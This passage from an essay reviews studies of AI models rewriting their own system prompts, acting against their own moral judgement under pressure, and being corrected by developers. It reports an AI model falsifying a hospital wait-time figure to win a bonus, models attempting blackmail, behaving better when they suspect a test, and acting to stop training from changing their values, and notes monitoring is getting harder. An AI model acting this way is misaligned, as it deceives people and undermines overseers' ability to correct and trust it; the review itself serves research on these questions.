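The quality of the models' work could evidently vary, and harmful causes affected it, but the models' own rankings made no detectable difference. The preferences in these rankings therefore don't seem to be final goals, at least in writing tasks. A model could revise what it says it values without changing any goal that guides its work.

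### Models that revise their own instructions

The most direct test of reflection lets models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions they read before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran this test on six models from 2024 and 2025. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, try it out in conversations, and then adopt it or declare itself finished. Some runs gave the model no aim, while others asked it to make itself happier or better, by whatever standard it chose.

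There were 54 runs. Both Claude models stopped on their own every time, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and ran for 101 rounds in another. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was less stable, and in 22 runs a model dropped the words an earlier version had used for at least one core value, such as honesty or safety. In one run, a Claude model cut its prompt to eight words, which didn't mention helpfulness.

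Stroganov also checked whether the changes were improvements. He had five of the models answer the same question under the old and new prompts, then asked the model running under the old prompt to pick the better answer without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, mostly after its first change. GPT-5.1 preferred the new answer in 3 of 18 and the old one in 8. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, though it had described its changes as significant improvements.

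The models judged their own evidence poorly. In 631 notes and explanations, they never considered that a single test conversation might have gone well or badly by chance. Better testing would help them write better prompts, but the comparison measured the quality of their answers, not whether their values were good. They also began with values that most people would approve of, so we can't tell from their stability whether reflection would have removed bad ones. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, each one's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so reflection had left the models near where they started.

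Reflection seems to have more effect on whether a model acts on its own judgement. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models what someone in a difficult situation should do, and separately put them in that person's place. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes. A wait below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

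In the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo did what it had judged wrong about one time in five. Its choices moved back towards its own judgement if it first reasoned about what was at stake, but not if it first did an equally long task unrelated to morality. This is a real form of correction, because the model's judgement is a standard that its conduct can fail to meet and reasoning brings its conduct closer to that standard, although the researcher had to prompt the reasoning.

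But the reasoning corrected the model's action without changing its judgement. In further scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo towards following the rule and away from protecting that person. It moved Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards contacting whoever could give approval, and the effect was about a seventh as large as before. If reasoning had been helping the models detect what was worth doing, it should have moved them towards protecting the person at risk over following the rule that endangered them.

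### Correction by developers

There is stronger evidence that developers can correct a model's conduct than that a model can correct its own final goals. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's model acted against its own judgement under pressure, while Ai2's showed no detectable tendency to do so. The difference came from the developers' training. None of these studies shows a model discovering that a final goal was bad and replacing it with a better one.

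Nor do models always leave such corrections to their developers: some have acted to stop training from changing their values, while others have not.

The fall in Claude's blackmail rate was also a correction by developers, because it came from Anthropic training the model on new examples. It is harder to say whether this training gave Claude better goals or made it better at recognizing tests. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning.

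A good test result is evidence of good goals only to the extent that a model with bad goals would be less likely to produce it. A model willing to blackmail someone might hold back whenever it suspected a test, so a good result is weaker evidence when the model may have noticed the test, even if it would have behaved the same way elsewhere.

Developers can also monitor what models do in actual use, but this may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misconduct are weakening.
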